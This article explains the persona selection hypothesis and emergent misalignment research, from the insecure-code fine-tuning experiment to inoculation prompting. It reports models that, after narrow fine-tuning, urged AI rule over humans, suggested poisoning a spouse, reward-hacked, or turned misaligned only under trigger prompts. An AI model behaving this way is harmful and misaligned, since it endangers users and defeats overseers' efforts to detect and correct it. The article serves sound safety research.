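# How small datasets select among personas that language models learn in pretraining

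## What does it mean for a small dataset to select a persona?

Persona selection is the hypothesis that a language model learns to imitate a very large number of characters from the text it is pretrained on, and that a much smaller amount of later training determines which of them the AI assistant resembles. The idea had been proposed earlier, but it became prominent after researchers reported in 2025 that training an ordinary assistant on a few thousand examples of faulty code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Persona selection is now a widely discussed explanation for that result.

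### How a language model becomes an assistant

A large language model is a program that estimates which token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model learns to predict the tokens in a corpus of books, news articles, computer code, forum threads and other text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the scale as trillions of tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. Given the start of an angry forum post, it will continue in the same tone, and nothing in its training favours a polite or truthful continuation over a likely one.

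Even so, a base model can serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", start it with some exchanges in which the Assistant is helpful (one early prompt had fourteen), and let the model write the Assistant's next line. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a proper assistant. Developers give the model dialogues of this kind and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to the ones they want. Fine-tuning is a more general term for further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, usually one far smaller than the pretraining data. People also fine-tune finished assistants, for instance to specialise them in reading radiology scans.

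### Why predicting text involves characters

The people who wrote the training corpus disagree with each other, and so do the characters they wrote about. Facts about the world are therefore not enough to predict what comes next in a text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt introduced Pat as a physicist, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 continued with Pat predicting that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead said that Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would fall first, and added that this was incorrect. The physics is the same in both versions, but the continuation changed to match what Pat would believe.

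A persona is a character with traits that go together, which a model can represent and speak as. Real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots can all be personas, and a model's repertoire is the full range of personas it can represent. The term does not imply that the program itself has a personality. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post by Marks and colleagues, compares discussing a persona's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense even though Hamlet is not real.

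### The insecure-code experiment

The experiment that tied personas to small datasets grew out of a study of how well language models can describe their own tendencies. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI had fine-tuned a model on risky gambles and found that it then described its own approach to decisions as "bold", as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts. Next they fine-tuned a model on code. They posted the results in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

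In each of the dataset's 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a simple programming task, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. One full example appears in the online discussion of *The persona selection model*. The user is building a telehealth app and pastes in an unfinished Python template for handling insurance details. The assistant completes it with a line that unpacks the incoming data using Python's marshal module, whose documentation warns never to use it on data from an untrusted source. The dataset contained no remarks about Hitler or about AI enslaving people.

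The researchers fine-tuned several models, chiefly GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, reports that the fine-tuned model produced insecure code over 80% of the time, whereas the original model rarely did. When the team asked the fine-tuned model to rate itself, it gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment (roughly, how well its goals and conduct fit human values) 40 out of 100. That low score prompted the team to try ordinary open-ended questions, and some of the answers were appalling. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze in them.

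Betley and his colleagues coined the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They measured it by sampling many answers and having another language model judge them. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that the judge scores as both misaligned and coherent, which excludes gibberish. On eight selected questions, the rate was about 20% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 0% for the original model. On a larger group of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was 5.9%, which is probably a better measure of how far the change spread because the team had handpicked the eight.

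The experiment's conclusions depend heavily on its controls. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work, Evans (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on secure code showed no misalignment, so training on code does not by itself produce the effect. The team also built a version of the dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for an educational reason, and training on it produced basically no misalignment either. This second control is more informative because the code was just as insecure as before but implied something different about whoever supplied it. A helpful tutor would write vulnerable code for a security class, while someone who adds it to a beginner's project without saying so is more like a saboteur.

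The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which they had fine-tuned to go along with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests (it would not give a recipe for napalm), but it answered innocent questions with malice much more often than the jailbroken model did. Its behavior therefore can't be explained by the loss of safety training alone.

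The effect varies across models and tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did not show it unless the researchers asked for code. Newer models showed it more often. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), cites rates of up to about 50%, but stresses that the finding does not describe how commercial assistants behave by default. Evans also found more misaligned answers when the same questions came inside a coding template like those in the training data. A misalignment rate therefore applies only to the test setup that produced it.

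Later work has reproduced the main result in some models but not all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the secure and insecure fine-tunes on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large models from Alibaba's Qwen series, with 30 answers to each of the eight questions. Alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a result of 0% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from the same series. An explanation of the effect should therefore allow for models in which it doesn't appear.

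The result surprised people because there is no obvious reason why learning to write unsafe code should change a model's opinion of the Nazis. Evans points out that the assistant only needed to be malicious on coding requests to do well on the training data, and could have behaved as before everywhere else. The small size of the dataset made the result even more surprising. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the research, told Quanta Magazine that the data for pretraining and for fine-tuning are "many orders of magnitude apart" in scale.

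### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out their explanation in February 2026. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They also claim that post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that users mainly deal with this character.

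One way to predict the effect of training is to ask what sort of character would respond to the input with the reply the model is learning to give. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, much as new evidence shifts a person's estimate of who they are dealing with. For the insecure code, Marks and colleagues suggest someone who wants to do harm, someone who sabotages users, or someone who is generally sarcastic. A competent and ethical assistant fits the examples badly. The Assistant would also pick up the character's other habits, which is why the damage would not stay within programming. The teaching control fits this account too, since a helpful assistant would supply vulnerable code on request. Anthropic compares the difference to that between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

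Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) had proposed nearly the same question, asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave in other situations. It describes a GPT-4o that was fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

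The theory allows post-training to teach skills that no persona in the corpus had, such as the syntax for operating software tools. It also doesn't require the Assistant to be one consistent character. Marks and colleagues describe a distribution over Assistant personas, which the conversation narrows further. This helps explain the 20%, because a mixture of characters would answer as a villain some of the time and as an ordinary assistant the rest. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant's traits can explain.

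This looseness lets the theory explain opposite results, as a commenter in the discussion of *The persona selection model* pointed out. If training on insecure code had left the model's other behaviour unchanged, a defender of the theory could have explained that just as well by saying that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, but otherwise decent. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that opens a file to every user of the machine. He added that the model should be compared with itself before fine-tuning, so even a modest shift towards malice counts. The commenter was not persuaded about the examples, since real programmers do use that command to make error messages go away.

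The objection has some force. The teaching control is good evidence that the implied situation matters as well as the code, but it does not show which character the code points to. A theory that fits either answer predicts little until somebody says in advance which one they expect. The commenter asked for surprising predictions of this kind instead of explanations after the fact.

Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including Andreas's argument that a model trained only on text can learn to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the text. They also credit the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators of many characters, and Shanahan and colleagues, who built on janus and wrote that the training set supplies "a vast repertoire of archetypes" for a dialogue agent to draw on.

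If the model had already learned the malicious character in pretraining, fine-tuning only had to select it, which would help explain why such a small dataset was enough. But that assumption needs separate evidence. An example like the telehealth one is a few hundred tokens long, so the 6,000 examples total perhaps two million tokens, about a millionth or less of the trillions used in pretraining. The fine-tuning data also contained no praise of Nazis for the model to copy. The new disposition could come from tiny contributions by very many documents, from a small, identifiable set of documents or examples, or from a character learned from many documents and then selected by the 6,000 examples.

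## What do the diffuse, concentrated and hybrid accounts each claim?

The question of where the malicious assistant came from can mean either how the model became able to write as a malicious character or why it writes as that character when a user asks an ordinary question. Discussions of emergent misalignment often treat these as one question. The diffuse, concentrated and hybrid accounts differ mainly in how they connect the two questions.

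### Capacity and disposition

A model has the capacity to play a character if some prompt will get it to write as that character and keep doing so. It has the disposition if it writes that way when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Before the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o could presumably have written a tyrant's speech if a user asked for one. Fine-tuning changed how it behaved when the prompt didn't ask for such a character.

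A prompt alone can show that a capacity exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) produced the assigned identity in 100% of checks. The prompt changed no parameters, so whatever the role required was already in the model. But on a score for how well the answers fitted the character's worldview, prompting reached 59.0, against 86.8 for fine-tuning on the character. Capacity is a matter of degree, and a test that only checks whether the model gives the right name will overstate it.

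A model's disposition to be misaligned and its capacity to portray a bad character may be hard to separate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to delete the disposition from a misaligned Qwen model while sparing its ability to depict a bad author on request. The ability fell slightly more than the disposition, but the difference was within the noise. Nadaf also prevented fine-tuning from changing certain weight directions that misaligned versions of the model share. This made the model somewhat less inclined towards misaligned answers, but its score for portraying a capable bad author dropped from 9.31 to 3.50. The same restriction on random directions left that score at 9.56. These results come from a single 14-billion-parameter model, and the deletion test had little statistical power, but they suggest that anyone who intervenes on a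 disposition should also measure the capacity.

A small dataset selects a persona if the model could already play the character and training on the dataset changes how likely it is to do so. The dataset creates a persona if no prompt could have got the model to play the character before training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing post-training as a process that "elicits rather than installs" personas. Nobody can try every prompt, so a claim that a dataset created a persona always rests on having failed to find a prompt that worked before training.

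### Defining the accounts by removing data

All three accounts are causal claims. The clearest way to state such a claim is to say what would happen if someone removed some of the data and retrained the model.

Finding the persona inside a model before fine-tuning would not show where the persona came from. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) that tracks a misaligned persona and existed before the fine-tuning, but makes no claim about where the direction came from. Nadaf extracted a similar structure from a model that had already been through post-training, so its origin is also uncertain.

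On the diffuse account, a broad trait is the sum of tiny contributions from very many documents. Removing any few thousand of them, even the fine-tuning examples, would hardly change the trait. Removing a large share of them would weaken it gradually.

The concentrated account claims that a trait depends on a small set of training examples, and that removing them would remove the trait even if all the other data stayed. In the few-documents form of this account, those examples are in the pretraining corpus, and might be some especially vivid stories about murderous machines. In the fine-tuning form, they are all or part of the fine-tuning set. A defender of the fine-tuning form can accept that the model needed pretraining to write English and Python, while claiming that it didn't need to have read about malicious people to become malicious.

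Few researchers hold a pure version of either form. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, come closest to the fine-tuning form. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training examples and is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Their main evidence is that test questions closer to the centre of the fine-tuning data draw out more "evilness" (the rank correlation between distance and evilness averages -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). However, they measure closeness in the base model's representations, so pretraining still determines which questions count as close. Nadaf describes a related view, the "accumulation account", in which changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Despite its name, this view has little to do with the diffuse account, because the effects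 that accumulate come from fine-tuning.

The few-documents form has prompted a search for the documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes 23 internal features that can make models misaligned and ranks a million web documents by how strongly they activate each one. It then examines whether such documents can induce emergent misalignment. A positive result would show that a concentrated set of them is enough to cause it, but not that the model needed those particular documents in pretraining, since thousands of others might have taught it the same thing.

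The hybrid account makes a prediction for each kind of removal:

- Without the selecting data, the assistant keeps its ordinary character, although a prompt can still bring out the other one.
- Without a handful of pretraining documents, almost nothing changes.
- Without all the documents that taught the model the character, the same fine-tuning set no longer has its broad effect. The model might learn to write insecure code and nothing more.

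In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each harmful fine-tuning example contributed to emergent misalignment, filtered the dataset by those estimates, and retrained. Misalignment rose or fell substantially depending on which examples they removed. This result counts against a strict diffuse account, but it can't distinguish the hybrid account from the fine-tuning form of the concentrated account, because the fine-tuning examples matter in both. Distinguishing those two requires changing the pretraining data.

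### A comparison of four conditions

Suppose a laboratory pretrains two models, one on a corpus that contains the material for a malicious persona and one on a corpus that lacks it. It turns both into ordinary assistants, then fine-tunes a copy of each on the selecting data, which gives four models. The misalignment rates below, in per cent, are invented to show what each account predicts.

| Account | Neither | Pretraining material only | Selecting data only | Both | Interaction |
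|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated (fine-tuning form) | 1 | 1 | 27 | 28 | 1 |
| Diffuse | 1 | 20 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 25 |

The interaction is the rate with both ingredients, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. For the hybrid row, this is 28 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 25. Equivalently, the selecting data adds 27 points when pretraining included the relevant material and 2 points when it didn't, a difference of 25.

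Only the hybrid account predicts a large interaction between the pretraining material and the fine-tuning data, because only on that account does each need the other to have its effect. On the diffuse account, the pretraining material has its effect whether or not anyone fine-tunes the model, so the two effects add up. They also roughly add up on the fine-tuning form of the concentrated account, where the fine-tuning data has its effect whether or not the model was pretrained on that material.

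An interaction measured in percentage points can be misleading, however. Suppose that each ingredient independently multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer, and that the rates (invented here) are 1% with neither, 5% with the pretraining material alone and 10% with the selecting data alone. The rate with both would then be about 37%. That is an interaction of 23 percentage points, even though neither ingredient changes the effect of the other on the odds. The hybrid row shows an interaction even when measured in odds. Its pretraining material has no effect alone, so multiplying the odds would predict a rate of only 3% with both, but the row's rate is 28%. The rates for each ingredient alone therefore matter as much as the interaction.

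The four conditions also can't distinguish the diffuse account from the version of the concentrated account in which a few documents are responsible for the trait, because removing all the pretraining material would remove the trait on either account. To tell them apart, the laboratory would have to remove the material in portions and see whether the trait faded gradually or disappeared when a few particular documents were removed.

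The closest real counterpart, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), uses a well-behaved persona. It pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For some of the models, about a tenth of the documents included short first-person reflections based on a written constitution. The models were then post-trained either on replies in that persona's voice or on ordinary replies to the same prompts. On a set of moral dilemmas, the replies in the persona's voice helped the models pretrained with the persona clearly more than they helped the plain models, which is the kind of interaction the hybrid account describes. The persona models scored 2.8 points better than the plain models before post-training, and the gap was 18.2 points after post-training on the persona's replies, though the two stages used different prompting methods.

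The result has limits as evidence for the hybrid account. The post-training set held 300,000 conversations, far more than the 6,000 examples of insecure code. With a smaller model and less pretraining, the final gap was only 2.2 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". That seems too strong, since the matching replies also improved the plain models.

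Two other studies varied the pretraining data and then fine-tuned on bad examples, but neither tested a model whose pretraining data entirely lacked the material for the bad persona. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out most text about AI. The base model chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios without the filter and 31% with it, so text about AI had some effect even without fine-tuning data to select a persona, which fits the diffuse account. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models became emergently misaligned, and no pretraining mix protected them consistently. This counts against the idea that the malicious persona comes specifically from stories about bad AIs. It is only weak evidence about the hybrid account in general, because the filter left in text about con artists, murderers and other human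 villains.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language, which gave them full control of pretraining. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They raised the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned the model to give such answers in one narrow area. As the share rose, the spread to other areas stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest task but roughly doubled on the hardest, from about 7% to 15%. The pretraining mix can therefore affect how far fine-tuning spreads, but a model that has seen misaligned answers in a third of its data can already produce them, so an informative comparison would start with a model that had seen none.

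### Hard cases

The data that selects a persona can also teach the model new content. A model fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, may pick up some security flaws it had never seen. When a model learns the syntax for software tools in post-training, Marks and colleagues explain this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. That explanation could fit anything a model learns, so "selection" should refer only to behaviour that the selecting data does not contain.

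Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. The model could have learned the bird names from fine-tuning, but the number of states was not in the fine-tuning set, so it must have learned that elsewhere. Minder and colleagues deliberately produced a similar case. They removed every post-training example that cited a given article of their constitution, and models that had seen the article in pretraining still cited it, on average, at 21% of the usual rate. Models pretrained without the article never cited it, but this was inevitable because they had not seen it in post-training either.

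Researchers have not settled how much a model can learn from scratch after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn novel encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to acquire real skill at difficult chess puzzles. Where fine-tuning teaches a whole new skill, "selection" is the wrong word for that part of the result.

A persona might also appear in only a handful of documents, such as a villain who exists in just five short stories. If the model learned everything about him from those stories, removing them would remove its capacity to behave like him, as in the few-documents form of the concentrated account. The assistant would still not behave like him until some data selected that persona, so the four conditions would show the large interaction of the hybrid account. The hybrid account would then be right that a small dataset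 selects the persona but wrong that many documents built it.

More likely, though, the five stories supply little beyond the villain's name and mannerisms, while the model has learned about cruelty and ambition from millions of other pages. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training included no examples of such answers. A tiny set of documents defined the character, but the model had learned German from other text. Anyone who claims that a persona depends on a few documents should therefore say which of its traits would disappear if those documents were removed.

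The definitions are hardest to apply to a blended persona that appears in no document. Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as an "interpolation of voices" from the corpus. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats personas as stable regions in a continuous space, where a character combines several traits at different strengths. Fine-tuning that produces a new blend has created a persona if the repertoire is a list of characters, but has selected one if the repertoire is a space that already contains that point.

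The second description is probably closer to how models work, but if every possible mixture already belongs to the repertoire, nothing could count as creating a persona, and the hybrid account would be true by definition. Marks and colleagues seem to think blending has limits. They note that characters who are comfortable with being switched off, or who coordinate with many copies of themselves, are rare in fiction, and they recommend adding such characters to the pretraining data. The hybrid account can still be tested if someone names a blend's ingredients beforehand. If the account is right, a model pretrained without the documents that taught one ingredient should, after the same fine-tuning, produce a character that lacks it.

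### When the dispute is only verbal

A defender of the diffuse account could accept every number in the hybrid row. They could say that very many documents give the model a prior, a set of starting probabilities for what the Assistant is like, and that the fine-tuning examples are evidence that shifts it. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view under the name "fine-tuning = conditioning" and consider it somewhat too strong as an account of all fine-tuning.

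The claim that a few thousand examples can move a diffuse prior far enough to raise the misalignment rate from 1% to 28% may be too strong, but it is compatible with the hybrid account. If it is true, many documents supplied the capacity and a small dataset settled the disposition. The diffuse and hybrid accounts would then predict the same rates in all four conditions and agree about which removals matter, so they would differ only in terminology.

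The disagreement is real if "diffuse" means that data influences a trait roughly in proportion to how much data there is. In that case, 6,000 examples should have almost no effect compared with trillions of tokens, and the insecure-code result is direct evidence against this view. The disagreement is also real if the prior covers separate traits rather than whole characters. Examples of sabotage in code should then make the assistant more likely to sabotage people's code without changing its opinion of the Nazis.

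## How could a few thousand examples outweigh trillions of words?

Pretraining on trillions of words teaches a model the behavior of many characters, but gives it little information about which of them the Assistant is. The fine-tuning examples bear directly on that question. If pretraining supplies a prior and fine-tuning supplies evidence, elementary probability theory shows that this evidence can quickly overturn a very lopsided prior, although the training of a real network follows the theory only loosely.

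### A model as a weighted mixture of personas

Suppose that a model can represent many personas, and that persona k would give reply y to prompt x with probability Pₖ(y | x). Each persona has a weight wₖ, and the weights sum to 1. The probability that the Assistant gives reply y is then a weighted average over all the personas:

P(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(y | x)

The model learns the probabilities Pₖ during pretraining. Pretraining and ordinary post-training together set the weights the assistant has before anyone fine-tunes it on bad examples.

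Bayes' rule then gives the effect of one training example. Multiply each persona's weight by the probability that this persona would have given the reply in the example, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 again. For a comparison between two personas, say a villain V and an ordinary helpful assistant A, the rescaling cancels out. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum, so after N examples:

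log-odds of V against A = log(w_V / w_A) + Σᵢ log[P_V(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P_A(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the prior log-odds. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the villain was more likely than the assistant to write that reply, and zero if they were equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat.

This sum is a mathematical version of the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view that Marks and colleagues discuss.

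Now suppose that a villain has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and that each example provides 0.01 nats of evidence for it, which means that the villain was about 1% more likely than the assistant to write that exact reply. The prior log-odds are −6.91, so reaching even odds takes 6.91 / 0.01, or about 691 examples. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, it takes about 1,382.

| Prior | Prior log-odds | Examples for even odds | Examples for 90% |
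|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.91 | 691 | 911 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.82 | 1,382 | 1,602 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | −20.72 | 2,073 | 2,293 |

The figure of 0.01 nats is invented, but it isn't high. If a saboteur would put a certain flaw in half of their replies and an ordinary assistant would put it in one in twenty, a single example with the flaw provides 2.3 nats of evidence for the saboteur. Three such examples would offset a prior of 1 in 1,000.

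The examples don't help distinguish between characters who would write the same code. Someone who hates everybody and someone who sabotages code but is otherwise kind may be equally likely to write the insecure-code dataset. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so fine-tuning leaves their relative weights unchanged. On this account, malice spreads beyond programming because characters who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are rare in what people write. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. This fits the account, because a character who is harmful in only one domain would not give bad answers in several.

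If each example supplied 0.01 nats of evidence, 6,000 examples would supply 60 nats, enough to make the villain almost certain under any prior in the table. GPT-4o's rate of about 20% still fits the formula if careless or sarcastic programmers are about as likely as villains to write the code, because the weights would then settle on a mixture of these personas.

### What removing documents would do

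Suppose a persona's prior weight is proportional to its share of the pretraining text. Removing 99.9% of the villain's sources would lower its prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, which would only double the number of examples needed to select it. Removing 99.9% of what remained would add another 691 examples. Filtering the corpus would therefore give little protection unless it removed almost all of the villain's sources.

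Removing every source is different, because if the model then can't represent the villain at all, his weight is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. The change probably wouldn't be completely abrupt. With very few sources left, the model would have only a vague idea of how the villain behaves, so each example would favour him by less. Cutting the evidence per example from 0.01 to 0.001 nats multiplies the number of examples needed by ten, a much greater effect than a thousandfold cut in the prior.

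This calculation illustrates the hybrid account, in which the outcome depends heavily on whether the persona was in the pretraining data but only weakly on how often. It crudely assumes that a persona's prior weight matches its share of the text. The word "Assistant" at the start of a reply makes some characters much more likely than others, and post-training presumably makes villains far less likely than their share of the corpus would suggest. But the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the prior, so even a thousandfold error in the prior changes that number by only 691.

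### Measuring the update with prompts

Researchers have measured this kind of update most closely in prompts, where the model's parameters stay fixed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, up to 128 examples in a prompt. Each example was a question about whether the model would say a particular statement, followed by the yes or no that a certain character would give. The five characters included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They then asked the model a new question and recorded the probability of the character's answer.

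They also steered the model, by adding a direction for the character to its activations at various strengths. Their equation for the combined effect is:

log-odds of the character = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The researchers treat steering as a change to the prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. They fitted the constants a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour.

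The exponent α determines how quickly added examples count for less. If α were 0, every example would count equally, as in the mixture formula. Earlier studies had found that the relevant loss on the nth example in a prompt falls roughly as A/n^α, so the total over N examples grows as N^(1−α).

The discount matters for the calculation about removing documents. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the number of examples at which the character takes over:

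N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the prior log-odds to be overcome would quadruple the number of examples needed, rather than double it as in the simple model. That is still far less than a thousandfold increase.

Bigelow and colleagues' predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting closely matched the model's behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities. For the crossover point N*, the correlation was 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, but it was only 0.87 for traits that the small model already tended to show. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants can fit many smooth transitions, so these results support the claim that steering and examples add up in log-odds more strongly than they support the claim that the model performs Bayesian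 inference.

The equation also has limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50:50, and in another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The method considers only one character and its opposite. In a follow-up, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model rated the emotions in a story after each sentence. The amount of evidence varied so much between texts that it was hard to model directly, and the ratings moved through a space of related emotions instead of between two options. A fine-tuning set has a more uniform format than a story, but its examples probably also differ in how much evidence they provide.

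None of these experiments changed a model's parameters. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that prompts and fine-tuning shift some of the same internal directions. This gives some reason to expect similar arithmetic in fine-tuning, but none of the work described here fitted this equation to a fine-tuning run.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also change the likelihood ratio without changing any of the replies in the fine-tuning data. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. As in the teaching control, a helpful assistant given that instruction would write the same code, so the code is weaker evidence for a villain. The ratio P_V / P_A moves towards 1, and its logarithm towards 0. If the instruction cut the evidence from 0.01 to 0.0005 nats per example, 6,000 examples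 would supply 3 nats instead of 60, and the villain's probability would rise from 0.1% to about 2%.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how strongly an instruction explains a reply as the log-probability that the original model assigns to the reply with the instruction, minus the log-probability it assigns without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the method on GPT-4.1 with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, one contained reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), and one contained only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example almost eliminated the misalignment from all three. The models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour, perhaps because a general statement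 about evil doesn't explain a specific habit like writing insecure code.

The wording of the instruction matters. A prompt about the subtle errors often found in the assistant's code prevented misalignment, but a closely matched placebo prompt that did not mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capital letters, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. When the training prompts included "You are Bob.", the model learned the capitals but much less of the Spanish. The prompt does not mention Spanish, but the model had already learned that Bob answers in Spanish, which was enough to explain the language of the training answers. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on the capitals, for reasons that remain unclear.

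If inoculation works by making the reply less surprising, instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training should protect better. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in four comparisons. The correlation was 0.57 for reward hacking and for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

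There are exceptions. None of the instructions tested on the base model Qwen-2-7B made it cheat before training, yet several protected it well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often don't elicit the bad behaviour before training, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests. These cases don't refute the likelihood-ratio explanation, because an instruction can make a bad reply more probable without making it common enough to appear in a sample. But they make the explanation harder to test by counting bad replies.

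Wichers and colleagues propose a simpler explanation that needs no personas. Training pushes a trait up to whatever level the examples reward. If the instruction has already raised the trait most of the way, little is left to learn:

change without the instruction = k × (level rewarded in training − level the instruction already produces)

The constant k measures how well the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the examples reward a sycophancy level of 80, the model starts at 10, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises sycophancy by 70 points, but training with an instruction that already produces a level of 75 raises it by only 5. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits, k was close to 1. Both explanations predict that stronger instructions protect better, so the correlations can't show which is right. The persona explanation is more useful in cases where an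 instruction about evil prevents damage from a dataset about recorder solos.

Anthropic has used the method in training its Claude models. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied emergent misalignment from reward hacking in a production reinforcement-learning setup, where a model generates its own attempts at tasks and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the model during training that this cheating was acceptable reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the instruction breaks an association, learned in pretraining, between cheating and general misalignment. This is close to the persona explanation, since that association would make cheating evidence of a bad character.

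### Misalignment behind triggers

The mixture formula gives each persona a single weight, but a model can learn different weights for different prompts. If every bad example in training comes with the same instruction, the data fits an assistant who is malicious when the instruction is present and normal otherwise. Inoculation could then hide the malicious persona when the instruction is absent, without preventing the model from adopting it when the instruction is present.

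Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. The teaching control had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked normal on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was placed inside a teacher's request like those in the training data. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

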